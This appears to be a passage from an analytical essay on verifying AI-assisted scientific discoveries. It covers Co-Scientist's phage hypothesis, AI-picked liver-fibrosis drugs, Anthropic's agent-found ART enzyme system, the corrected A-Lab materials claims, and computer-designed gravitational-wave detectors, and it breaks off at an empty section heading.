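The top answer matched the group's unpublished finding. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether someone had got into his computer, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that nobody had. He later told the BBC that the other four ideas also made sense, and that his group had started work on one they had never considered.

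A withheld answer is a strong test for the same reasons as CASP's hidden structures. Co-Scientist could not have copied the finding from a published paper, and nobody could adjust the question after seeing how the system did. The comparison was also quick because the group had already done the experiments. Those experiments are still the only reason to believe the top answer, since without them Penadés would have had five plausible ideas and no way to tell which was right.

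CASP uses dozens of targets, however, while this test used only one question, chosen by someone who knew the answer. If ten explanations had been equally plausible, a random ranking would have put the right one first 10% of the time and in the top five half the time. Ranking the right answer first is therefore more impressive than including it in a list of five, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often Co-Scientist would do so.

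### Hints in the earlier papers

Penadés withheld the answer from Co-Scientist, but one of the two papers he gave it was a 2023 paper by his group whose title states that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. New Scientist pointed this out in 2025. Anyone who had read the paper knew about the stolen tails and needed only to suggest that they might come from a wider range of phages. The paper was therefore a source of leakage, like the near-copies in the protein benchmarks.

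Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together. His own group had the same pieces and took years to put them together. They had assumed that an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and took some time to discover that it could also pick them up outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the hypothesis faster because it overlooked this assumption. Overlooking such assumptions would have been useful here but might produce a lot of nonsense elsewhere.

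I think the objection and the reply are both right, and that they answer different questions.

A biologist who wants good ideas has no reason to mind that Co-Scientist drew on published clues, since every scientist does. But the clues make it harder to tell how the system would do on a problem where nobody has published half of the answer. Penadés's question also gave the system a clue, because it identified the spread between species as something that needed explaining, and finding that out had been part of the research.

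To help measure the effect of the hints, someone could have given the same page and the same two papers to a control group of a dozen phage biologists from outside the research group. If most of them had ranked borrowed tails first, the test would have shown that Co-Scientist can read a paper as well as a specialist can, which is useful but not remarkable. An easier test would have been to run the system again without the 2023 paper.

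### Drugs for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. Nobody knew which drugs, if any, would work. Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue that leads to cirrhosis, which kills about 1.4 million people a year.

Peltz had already narrowed the search by asking about epigenomic changes, which alter how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested drugs against three targets: histone deacetylases (HDACs), enzymes that modify the proteins DNA winds around; DNMT1, an enzyme that attaches chemical marks to DNA; and BRD4, a protein that helps to switch genes on. Peltz chose two other drugs himself, based on his own literature review and decades of experience.

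His group tested the drugs on organoids, which are tiny clusters of human liver cells grown in a dish. They started the scarring by adding TGF-β, a signalling protein that makes certain cells produce collagen. Organoids given TGF-β but no drug show how much scarring to expect without treatment, and organoids given neither show the normal state. The group also had to check that the cells survived, because a toxic drug would also stop them making collagen.

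Neither of Peltz's drugs helped. Two of Co-Scientist's three, which target HDACs and BRD4, reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells, and Google DeepMind reports that they also promoted the regeneration of liver cells. One HDAC drug, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States for a type of lymphoma, so doctors know a good deal about its side effects.

This is good evidence about the drugs but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. Suppose exactly two of the five drugs work and neither chooser had any skill. Three of the ten possible pairs of drugs fall entirely within Co-Scientist's list, so a result this favourable to Co-Scientist would happen by luck 30% of the time.

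### From a cell assay to a treatment

A cell assay can show that a drug affects particular cells, at a particular dose, over a few days. An organoid has no blood supply and no gut, so the assay can't show whether enough of a swallowed drug would reach the liver, or what the drug would do to the rest of the body. The scarring in an organoid is also new, whereas a patient's has usually built up over years. A drug that prevents collagen from forming may do little about existing collagen.

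The assay also doesn't show how the drug reduces scarring. Co-Scientist hypothesized that epigenomic changes drive fibrosis, and the HDAC drug worked as the hypothesis predicts. But HDACs also act on proteins that aren't involved in packaging DNA, and changing the activity of hundreds of genes at once could reduce scarring in many ways. To test the mechanism, a biologist could give the cells an altered HDAC that still does its job but that the drug cannot bind. If the drug still reduced scarring in those cells, it would have to be working through something else. A chemist who wanted to design a better drug would need to know what it should bind to.

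A prediction can pass a laboratory test and still be wrong about the biology. Rachel Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, describes a neural network trained on 22 million enzymes. Its developers used it to predict what 450 enzymes whose functions were unknown do. Their paper in *Nature Communications* included successful test-tube experiments on three of the predictions, one of which was that the enzyme YciO does the same job as the enzyme TsaC. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard knew from earlier research that this was wrong, because bacteria that have YciO still die without TsaC. YciO's activity in the test tube was about 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. De Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues checked the full list of predictions and found hundreds of likely errors.

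Biologists therefore look for several kinds of evidence, which usually take longer and cost more to gather the closer they come to tests in patients. The times and costs below are rough and vary widely between fields.

| Evidence | What it adds | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the literature | No known result contradicts the hypothesis | Hours to days | Up to hundreds of dollars |
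| Held-out data | The hypothesis predicts results that played no part in forming it | Days to months | Mostly salaries, if the data exist |
| Cell assay | The effect occurs in living cells | Weeks to months | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Independent replication | Another laboratory gets the same effect | Months to years | Often more than the original experiment |
| Animal study | The effect occurs in a whole body | Months to two years | Tens of thousands of dollars to over a million |
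| Trials in patients | People benefit, at a known risk | Often six years or more | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars |

Agents can do much of the work at the first two levels, but that work needs checking too. Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. Errors in the data are harder to see. Laura Luebbert, writing on Anthropic's website in 2026, describes a test in which six AI systems had to collect virus sequences from a public database. Their average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. One of the older models, Claude Sonnet 4, was asked for the same 266 Ebola sequences three times and returned 106, 15 and 5. The set of 106 looked reasonable but contained nothing from Guinea. A family tree built from it dated the common ancestor of the 2014 outbreak's viruses to April, whereas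 a complete set gives January, and nothing in the tree would have alerted a reader to the mistake. Luebbert's team then gave the agents a conventional program for retrieving the sequences, and every system scored above 90%.

Laboratory tests can be fairly quick when the question is simple. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company took under three weeks to make and test 1,260 proteins designed by Claude. The company tested only whether each protein sticks to its target. Automated laboratories may speed up such work further.

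Independent replication is easy to skip because journals and funders do little to reward it. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, tried to repeat 193 experiments from prominent papers but completed only 50, often because the papers omitted details needed to repeat them. In those 50, the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. The hypotheses tested came from humans and had passed peer review, so there is no reason to expect better from AI hypotheses that have passed a single assay in the laboratory that proposed them. Even among drugs that reach human trials, only about one in ten is approved.

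In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems that learn from laboratory feedback get little information to learn from, because biological tests are slow and expensive, and their results are often ambiguous.

### The enzyme system that Claude agents found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

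The system, which Anthropic calls ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), is in the DNA of jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene whose function is unknown, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Each repeating unit is about 200 DNA letters long, according to Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues.

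The repeats attracted attention because their layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a row of repeats stores short sequences that the cell copies into RNA, which guides a protein to cut matching DNA. If ART's enzyme is also guided by its array, biologists might be able to supply guides of their own. At present this is an analogy based on the layout. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, notes that ART arrays have between 3 and 21 copies of the repeat and that none has the cas genes found beside CRISPR arrays.

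Constantin also describes the search, which aimed to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent did each task and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a detour in which one agent, reading the raw DNA next to an odd enzyme, recorded that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the copies, checked whether any known system had the same layout and looked for earlier papers on it before writing the pattern up for the scientists.

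Anyone with the phage's sequence can easily check that the array exists by counting the repeats. Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* also supported this finding. Fifteen minutes after infection, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA. A phage is unlikely to make so much of something useless, so the array probably matters to it.

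Nobody has shown what the array does. Constantin reports that Anthropic's team has not yet established that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. When Anthropic revised its announcement on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown. *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) lists what remains to be tested before ART could become a tool, including what the short RNAs target and what the partner protein does. One obvious experiment is to mix the purified enzyme with the RNAs and look for new DNA. Another is to delete the array from a phage and see whether the phage infects bacteria less well.

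### Whether it was an AI discovery

Some biologists objected that Anthropic had overstated the importance of a pattern. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* explains that the enzyme was already known and that the agents had found only the repeats around it. In a widely shared post, which the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed, one biologist wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports this up to a point. Japanese researchers described CRISPR repeats in 1987, but scientists did not show that they protect bacteria from phages until 2007, or turn the system into a programmable tool until 2012. The later work received most of the fame, but it could not have happened if people had ignored the repeats.

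Others disputed that the pattern was new. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the array and the partner gene. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any earlier publication. Feng Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a pioneer of CRISPR, reviewed the report for the company and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

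Mestre's claim counts against Anthropic having noticed the repeats first, but it also makes the result more credible. If two groups noticed the same repeats independently, their agreement is evidence that the repeats are worth attention.

Whether they were independent is also in dispute. Mestre's team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the new finding matched the team's work. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the conversations to train later models. The company denied that Claude had trained on any user transcripts and said that its biologists had no access to them. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway.

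No published evidence settles whether leakage from the training data helped the agent find the array. Yoon and colleagues argue from the session transcripts that the agent recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is enough to explain how the agent found the array, but it doesn't rule out that something in the training data made the agent more likely to look there. Researchers could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If the older model also found the array, leakage would not be needed to explain the result. If it didn't, the reason might only be that older models are less capable.

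The agents' share of the work is easier to establish. Bot Mutiny compares Anthropic's statements about it. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report is the most specific of these accounts, and it supports the claim that agents picked out the array on their own and people then decided how to investigate it.

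Some philosophers would deny that this makes Claude a discoverer, because they think a discoverer must understand what it has found. Duede and Friedman reject this requirement in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* and hold that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in what is known. Their view seems better for cases like this, since the people who first described CRISPR's repeats did not understand them either. On either view, the agents found a pattern in phage DNA, and experiments have yet to establish its purpose.

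## An automated laboratory that reported new materials

Anthropic's agents found the repeats in phage DNA, but human scientists did the laboratory work. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California had already tried to automate laboratory work, including deciding whether an experiment had succeeded. The A-Lab makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders, and the researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* published a correction in 2026.

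### How the A-Lab works

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose compounds to make from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. A compound counts as stable in these calculations if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has a lower energy. The team kept compounds that were stable, or within 10 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom of being stable, and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals. They also removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in data from about 24,000 publications. Of the 432 compounds left, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the team chose those with readily available ingredients.

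For each target, a program trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer. Software then estimated which compounds the product contained. The A-Lab stopped if the target made up more than half of the product, and otherwise tried another recipe.

This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes produced two phosphates that would release only 8 meV per atom by reacting further. The software switched to ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield reached 75%. The software's interpretation of the X-ray data therefore determined both what the robots did next and what the team reported, so a false identification of the target would end the search.

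### What a diffraction pattern shows

The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from neighbouring layers travel different distances, and they reinforce each other only if the difference is a whole number of wavelengths. This gives Bragg's law, nλ = 2d sin θ, where n is that whole number, λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing of the layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The detector records a peak at an angle of 2θ from the original beam. For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 Å and layers 4.2 Å apart, the first peak is at about 21.1°.

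The positions of the peaks reveal the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms the unit contains and where they sit, since atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A known compound therefore has a recognisable pattern, but a powder may contain several compounds whose peaks overlap.

Chemists use Rietveld refinement to work out what is in a powder. They propose one or more crystal structures, calculate the diffraction pattern these would produce, and adjust details such as the spacings and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. They summarise the remaining mismatch in a single number.

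A small mismatch does not prove that the proposed structure is correct. A less symmetrical structure has more adjustable numbers, so it can fit better even if it is wrong. A mixture of known compounds may fit as well as a single new one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the only peak that distinguishes two structures may be so small that missing it hardly changes the overall score.

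### When two metals share the same sites

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating. The two metals can mix in any proportion, occupying the same sites at random. Chemists call this a disordered crystal, or a solid solution. The Materials Project predicted an ordered compound, Mg₃NiO₄, in which nickel occupies one particular metal site out of every four.

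X-ray diffraction can distinguish these two crystals. In the ordered one, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that contain only magnesium, so the pattern repeats every 4.2 Å and gives the peak at 21.1°. In the disordered crystal, all the layers are the same on average and lie 2.1 Å apart. There is no peak at 21.1° because reflections from neighbouring layers are half a wavelength out of step at that angle and cancel.

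The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues also checked its composition from the spacing, which changes steadily from 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide. The sample's spacing was 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way from the first value to the second. So the sample had the intended proportions of magnesium and nickel, but it was an ordinary solid solution that chemists had studied for decades.

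The prediction missed this because the calculations put a whole atom on every site and assume a temperature of absolute zero. In a hot furnace, a crystal tends towards the arrangement with the lowest free energy, E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. Entropy is greater when the atoms can be arranged in more ways. If nickel occupies a fraction x of the metal sites at random, the entropy per metal site is −k[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)], where k is Boltzmann's constant. For x = ¼, this is about 0.56k, which at 1,000 °C lowers the free energy by about 62 meV per metal site, or 31 meV per atom once the oxygen is counted. That is an upper limit, because real mixtures are not perfectly random, but it is three times the 10 meV margin the team used to select targets.

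X-rays are less helpful when the two metals have similar numbers of electrons. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, another target, contains chromium (24 electrons) and iron (26), so its ordered and disordered forms have almost the same pattern. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main distinguishing peak should be at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

### The reanalysis

According to Chemistry World (2024), Robert Palgrave of University College London criticised the A-Lab paper on X soon after it appeared, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University suggested that they work on a fuller analysis together. Their group (Leeman and colleagues) digitised the published graphs to recover the diffraction data. They then refitted many of the patterns with the same refinement program the A-Lab had used, but tested whether known compounds from the ICSD could explain them.

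Leeman and colleagues examined 43 products, the 41 from the original count and two that the A-Lab team had obtained after stepping in by hand. In the A-Lab's results, 36 of these were listed as successes and seven as partial successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 successes.

| Problem | Cases out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the metals are ordered, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | Five relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians |
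| The fit is too poor to support the structure | 18 | KBaPrWO₆, where obvious peaks are unexplained |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, fitted as a disordered crystal |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two known compounds, which made up 65% of the sample, and two of the original ingredients, which made up the rest. The sample looked more like the product of an unfinished reaction than a new material.

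They accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its targets as predicted, but concluded that it had discovered no new materials, because other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

The evidence for this is stronger for some compounds than for others. A missing peak is direct evidence against the ordered Mg₃NiO₄. For many of the phosphates, Leeman and colleagues made only preliminary matches to known compounds and did not claim that their fits were definitive. These matches are enough to reject a claim of discovery, because they show that the A-Lab's data did not establish a new compound, but they do not prove that the predicted compound was absent.

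### The reply and the correction

In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms. He provided more data and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and the corrected version replaces "novel" with "inorganic". In the *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the new analysis. The team removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes,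 they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The corrected count is 36 out of 57 targets, or 63%. The 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined were a different set, which included the two that needed human help.

The two groups can disagree about whether the same crystal is a success. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same composition and basic crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties, and because the disordered version is often already known. This is a problem of fidelity, because the software may have correctly recognised a broad family of structures, but the paper claimed a particular new member of that family.

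The manual reanalysis answers one of the criticisms. The team checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern and report that, in the 36 confirmed cases, only fits that included the target were satisfactory. This supports the claim that the A-Lab can make many of the compounds it aims for, at least in disordered form. The reanalysis provides little evidence that the compounds are new, since Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. They found no earlier report of KBaPrWO₆, for instance, but Leeman and colleagues consider the fit for that compound too poor to show that the A-Lab made it.

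### The same problem in GNoME and MatterGen

The A-Lab team had checked its targets against calculations from Google DeepMind, which announced its own predictions in November 2023. DeepMind's GNoME system had proposed 2.2 million crystal structures, of which the company listed 384,870 as stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" for any that were at once credible, novel and useful.

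Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten of the stable entries at random and found a known compound with a matching or closely related structure for each. In most cases, the prediction had put similar metals on separate sites, which made the crystal less symmetrical. But ten is a small sample. Even if a quarter of the entries, nearly 100,000 compounds, had no known counterpart, there would be about a 6% chance that ten random picks all had one.

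Their statistics for the whole list are better evidence of a systematic problem. Many crystals have a centre of symmetry, a point about which every atom has a matching atom on the opposite side. The four most common symmetry types on DeepMind's list all lack one, and together they make up about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of known structures. Artificial ordering would produce a difference like this.

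Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stands by "all claims" in its paper. According to 404 Media, Cheetham and Seshadri had not yet found a strikingly novel compound in the list but expected it to contain some.

A later dispute concerned MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures. To demonstrate it, Microsoft's researchers chose a predicted compound, TaCr₂O₆, which has one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, and made what they took to be a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2025) reports in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the product was TaCrO₄, which has equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms. Chemists had described this compound in the early 1970s, and it was in MatterGen's training data.

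The usual charges of the atoms make this plausible. Tantalum is usually +5, chromium is often +3 and oxygen is −2, so one atom of each metal balances four oxygens. In TaCr₂O₆, the metals' charges would add up to +11 and the oxygens' to −12, so some of the metal atoms would need a less usual charge. We can't tell from one mistaken identification how often MatterGen proposes known compounds, but this example was chosen to show that it could find new ones.

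### Stable, makeable, new and useful

"Discovering a material" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the compound is stable. This claim usually comes from a calculation, which can be wrong. Szymanski and colleagues suspected an error when every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that the database lists as highly unstable.

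A stable compound may still be difficult to make. Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target, and success did not clearly depend on a target's calculated stability. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures. People obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the products or heating the ingredients to higher temperatures. Programs that predict whether a compound can be made have little data on failures to learn from. *From prediction to realization* contrasts the millions of structures that AI systems have predicted to be stable with the several hundred made by the time of publication.

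A compound's absence from one database is weak evidence that it is new. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, for example, omits many known compounds, especially disordered ones. A claim that a compound is new because of how its atoms are ordered also needs evidence of that order.

Showing that a material is useful requires measuring its properties, which the A-Lab team did not attempt. Some predicted materials are unlikely to be useful even if the predictions are correct. More than 18,000 entries on DeepMind's list of materials predicted to be stable contain actinium, promethium or protactinium. Cheetham and Seshadri note that a tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of the relevant actinium isotope.

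### Testing an automated checker

The A-Lab's refinement software had very little testing before the team relied on it. Its developers trained it on eight diffraction patterns from separately made samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. It estimated the proportions in these mixtures reasonably well, but a program that was wrong half the time would still pass all three tests one time in eight. The A-Lab's targets were also much more complicated than the test mixtures, often with four or more elements and possible disorder. Training rewarded the software for reducing the mismatch between calculated and measured patterns, the score that Leeman and colleagues warn against relying on alone.

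A separate neural network made the initial identification and gave a confidence score. The score came from running 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, and counting how many agreed. All the versions had learned from the same examples, so they could all make the same mistake. Only a test on known samples could show whether the score matched how often the network was right.

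A better test would use samples whose contents chemists had established by other methods. Some should contain the target, and others only its ingredients, a known disordered relative, or a mixture of familiar compounds. The test should be blind, like CASP, and specialists should interpret the same patterns independently. The results should include how often the software reports a target that is absent, because this error matters more as real discoveries become rarer. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 samples, of which ten contain a new compound. If the software correctly identifies nine of the ten but also reports a new compound in 10% of the other 90, it will report 18 discoveries, half of them false.

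The software also needs a way to report that the data are inconclusive. The corrected A-Lab paper does this for four compounds, but people made that judgment, not the software. Szymanski and colleagues recommend adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future autonomous laboratories, and Leeman and colleagues consider measurements of composition as important as measurements of structure. When two metals are hard to distinguish with X-rays, neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish them, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei rather than electrons.

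Sisson (2026) reported in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that by June 2026, robots were running experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy. A jammed robot arm is easy to notice, and the A-Lab pauses the affected task until someone fixes the arm. But when the software misidentifies a powder, the A-Lab records a success and moves on to the next target.

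## Gravitational-wave detectors designed by computer

A computer search has produced a set of designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Nobody has built one, so physicists rely on simulations to check them, whereas chemists could check the A-Lab's claims against measurements of real powders. Physicists have still worked out how three of the designs operate, before anyone has tested them experimentally.

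### How a detector senses a gravitational wave

A gravitational wave stretches space slightly in one direction and squeezes it in the perpendicular direction, then does the reverse. A laser interferometer detects this by comparing the lengths of two perpendicular arms. A partly transparent mirror, called a beam splitter, sends half of a laser beam down each arm. Mirrors at the far ends return the light, and the two halves recombine. Operators set the arm lengths so that the halves almost cancel. When a wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the halves cancel less completely, and more light reaches a light sensor.

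The American observatory LIGO has two interferometers with arms 4 km long. Each is built to measure a change in arm length smaller than one ten-thousandth of a proton's width (Kalau, 2026, *Two L-shaped detectors sit 3,002 kilometres apart in Louisiana and Washington*), or roughly 4 parts in 10²³ of the arm's length. Extra mirrors enlarge the effect by making the light travel along each arm about 300 times.

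Ground vibrations, the jiggling of warm mirror coatings and the light itself can all hide such a small change. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a detector receives N photons on average, the actual count typically varies by √N, or a fraction 1/√N of the total. Making the laser 100 times more powerful therefore cuts this fractional variation, called shot noise, to a tenth. But photons also push on the mirrors, and the random part of that push becomes ten times larger. This radiation-pressure noise is worst at low frequencies, because the mirror has longer to move before the push changes.

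In a simple interferometer, the best compromise between the two noises leaves a minimum noise level called the standard quantum limit. Heavier mirrors and longer arms lower this limit. Because both noises come from the same light, other arrangements of mirrors can make them partly cancel.

### A layout with removable parts

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025). They estimated that one laser and ten mirrors or beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts. Each layout also has distances and reflectivities to adjust, so they could not try them all one by one.

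They devised a single general layout instead. It is a grid of cells, each with four mirrors around a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator, a device that treats light differently depending on its direction of travel. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program can remove a mirror by gradually raising its transmission. It can therefore choose between layouts by adjusting numbers a little at a time, which computers do well. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463. One group of settings reproduces Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors.

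A simulator called Finesse calculates each design's noise and its response to a gravitational wave at 100 frequencies. An optimiser called Urania starts with a pool of thousands of mostly random designs and runs about a thousand optimisations in parallel. Each run adjusts a design's settings step by step in whichever direction improves the score, and the improved version replaces the old one. Urania picks better designs more often and adds small random changes to avoid getting stuck. It also tries removing parts that have no effect.

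The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Scores barely changed for long periods, then jumped when a new technique appeared in a design. The method is numerical optimisation, although Krenn and colleagues call it artificial intelligence. It uses no language model and no neural network trained on examples.

### Gains over Voyager

Krenn and colleagues give the number of successful designs as 50 in some places, but their breakdown adds up to 59.

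| Target | Frequencies | Designs | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

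The "tuned" column is the fairer comparison. Krenn and colleagues adjusted more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range, so any remaining gain should come from the new layout. For early black holes, tuning the human design alone produced much of the apparent ninefold gain.

These figures are for the most favourable frequency in each range. The average gain over tuned Voyager was 4.1 for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers and only 1.6 for supernovae. A detector twice as sensitive reaches twice as far and so covers eight times the volume of space. On this basis, Krenn and colleagues expected up to 69 times as many neutron-star signals and 3.8 times as many supernovae. A later abstract of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* gives the largest gain in volume as 50-fold. The supernova estimate is more doubtful, because cubing the distance assumes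 that sources are spread evenly through space, and LIGO could probably detect a supernova only in or near our own galaxy.

The search had several fixed limits, mostly following Voyager's design. No light path could be longer than 4 km, and the mirrors had to weigh between 10 g and 200 kg. Each component lost at least five millionths of the light. The designs could use squeezed light, which has less randomness in one property and more in another. Squeezing was limited to 10 decibels, a tenfold reduction in noise power. The main comparison included quantum noise and laser fluctuations, but not seismic or thermal noise.

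The results therefore don't show that a new layout is the best way to improve a detector. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) kept a conventional layout and used machine learning to fit longer arms into the Spanish countryside. In their simulations, a detector with 44 km of arms in total could detect neutron-star mergers about six times as far away as Advanced LIGO can with 8 km. LIGO's plans have also changed, and *LIGO A♯* (Sun, Kuns and colleagues, 2026) describes another upgrade.

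### Whether the simulator is right

Running Finesse again can verify a design's score, but it can't validate the design if Finesse has the physics wrong. *Frequency domain interferometer simulation with higher-order spatial modes*, a 2003 paper on Finesse, thanks many people for testing the program, including the team behind the GEO 600 detector in Germany. This testing is a reason to trust Finesse for familiar instruments.

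An optimiser is more likely than a human designer to expose a simulator's errors. If Finesse overrates one design in a million, a physicist sketching layouts will probably never come across it, but a search for high scores will tend to find it. Krenn and colleagues ran into a related problem when they calculated sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies. Urania produced designs with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. These designs scored well but were not good detectors across the whole range. This was a failure of fidelity, because the score misrepresented the detector even if Finesse's results were correct at every tested frequency.

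Checking more frequencies solved that problem. To look for errors in Finesse itself, physicists could run the best designs through an independently written simulator, just as volunteers ran Alpöge's proof through several kernels. Agreement between simulators would be weaker evidence than agreement between kernels, because two simulators can leave out the same physical effect.

Newer methods add another layer of approximation. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate Finesse because the simulator is slow. They used the network to generate designs, checked them with Finesse, and added the results to the training data. Within hours, this method found better designs than direct optimisation did in five days. The checks can reveal the network's errors but not errors in Finesse itself.

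### Whether anyone could build one

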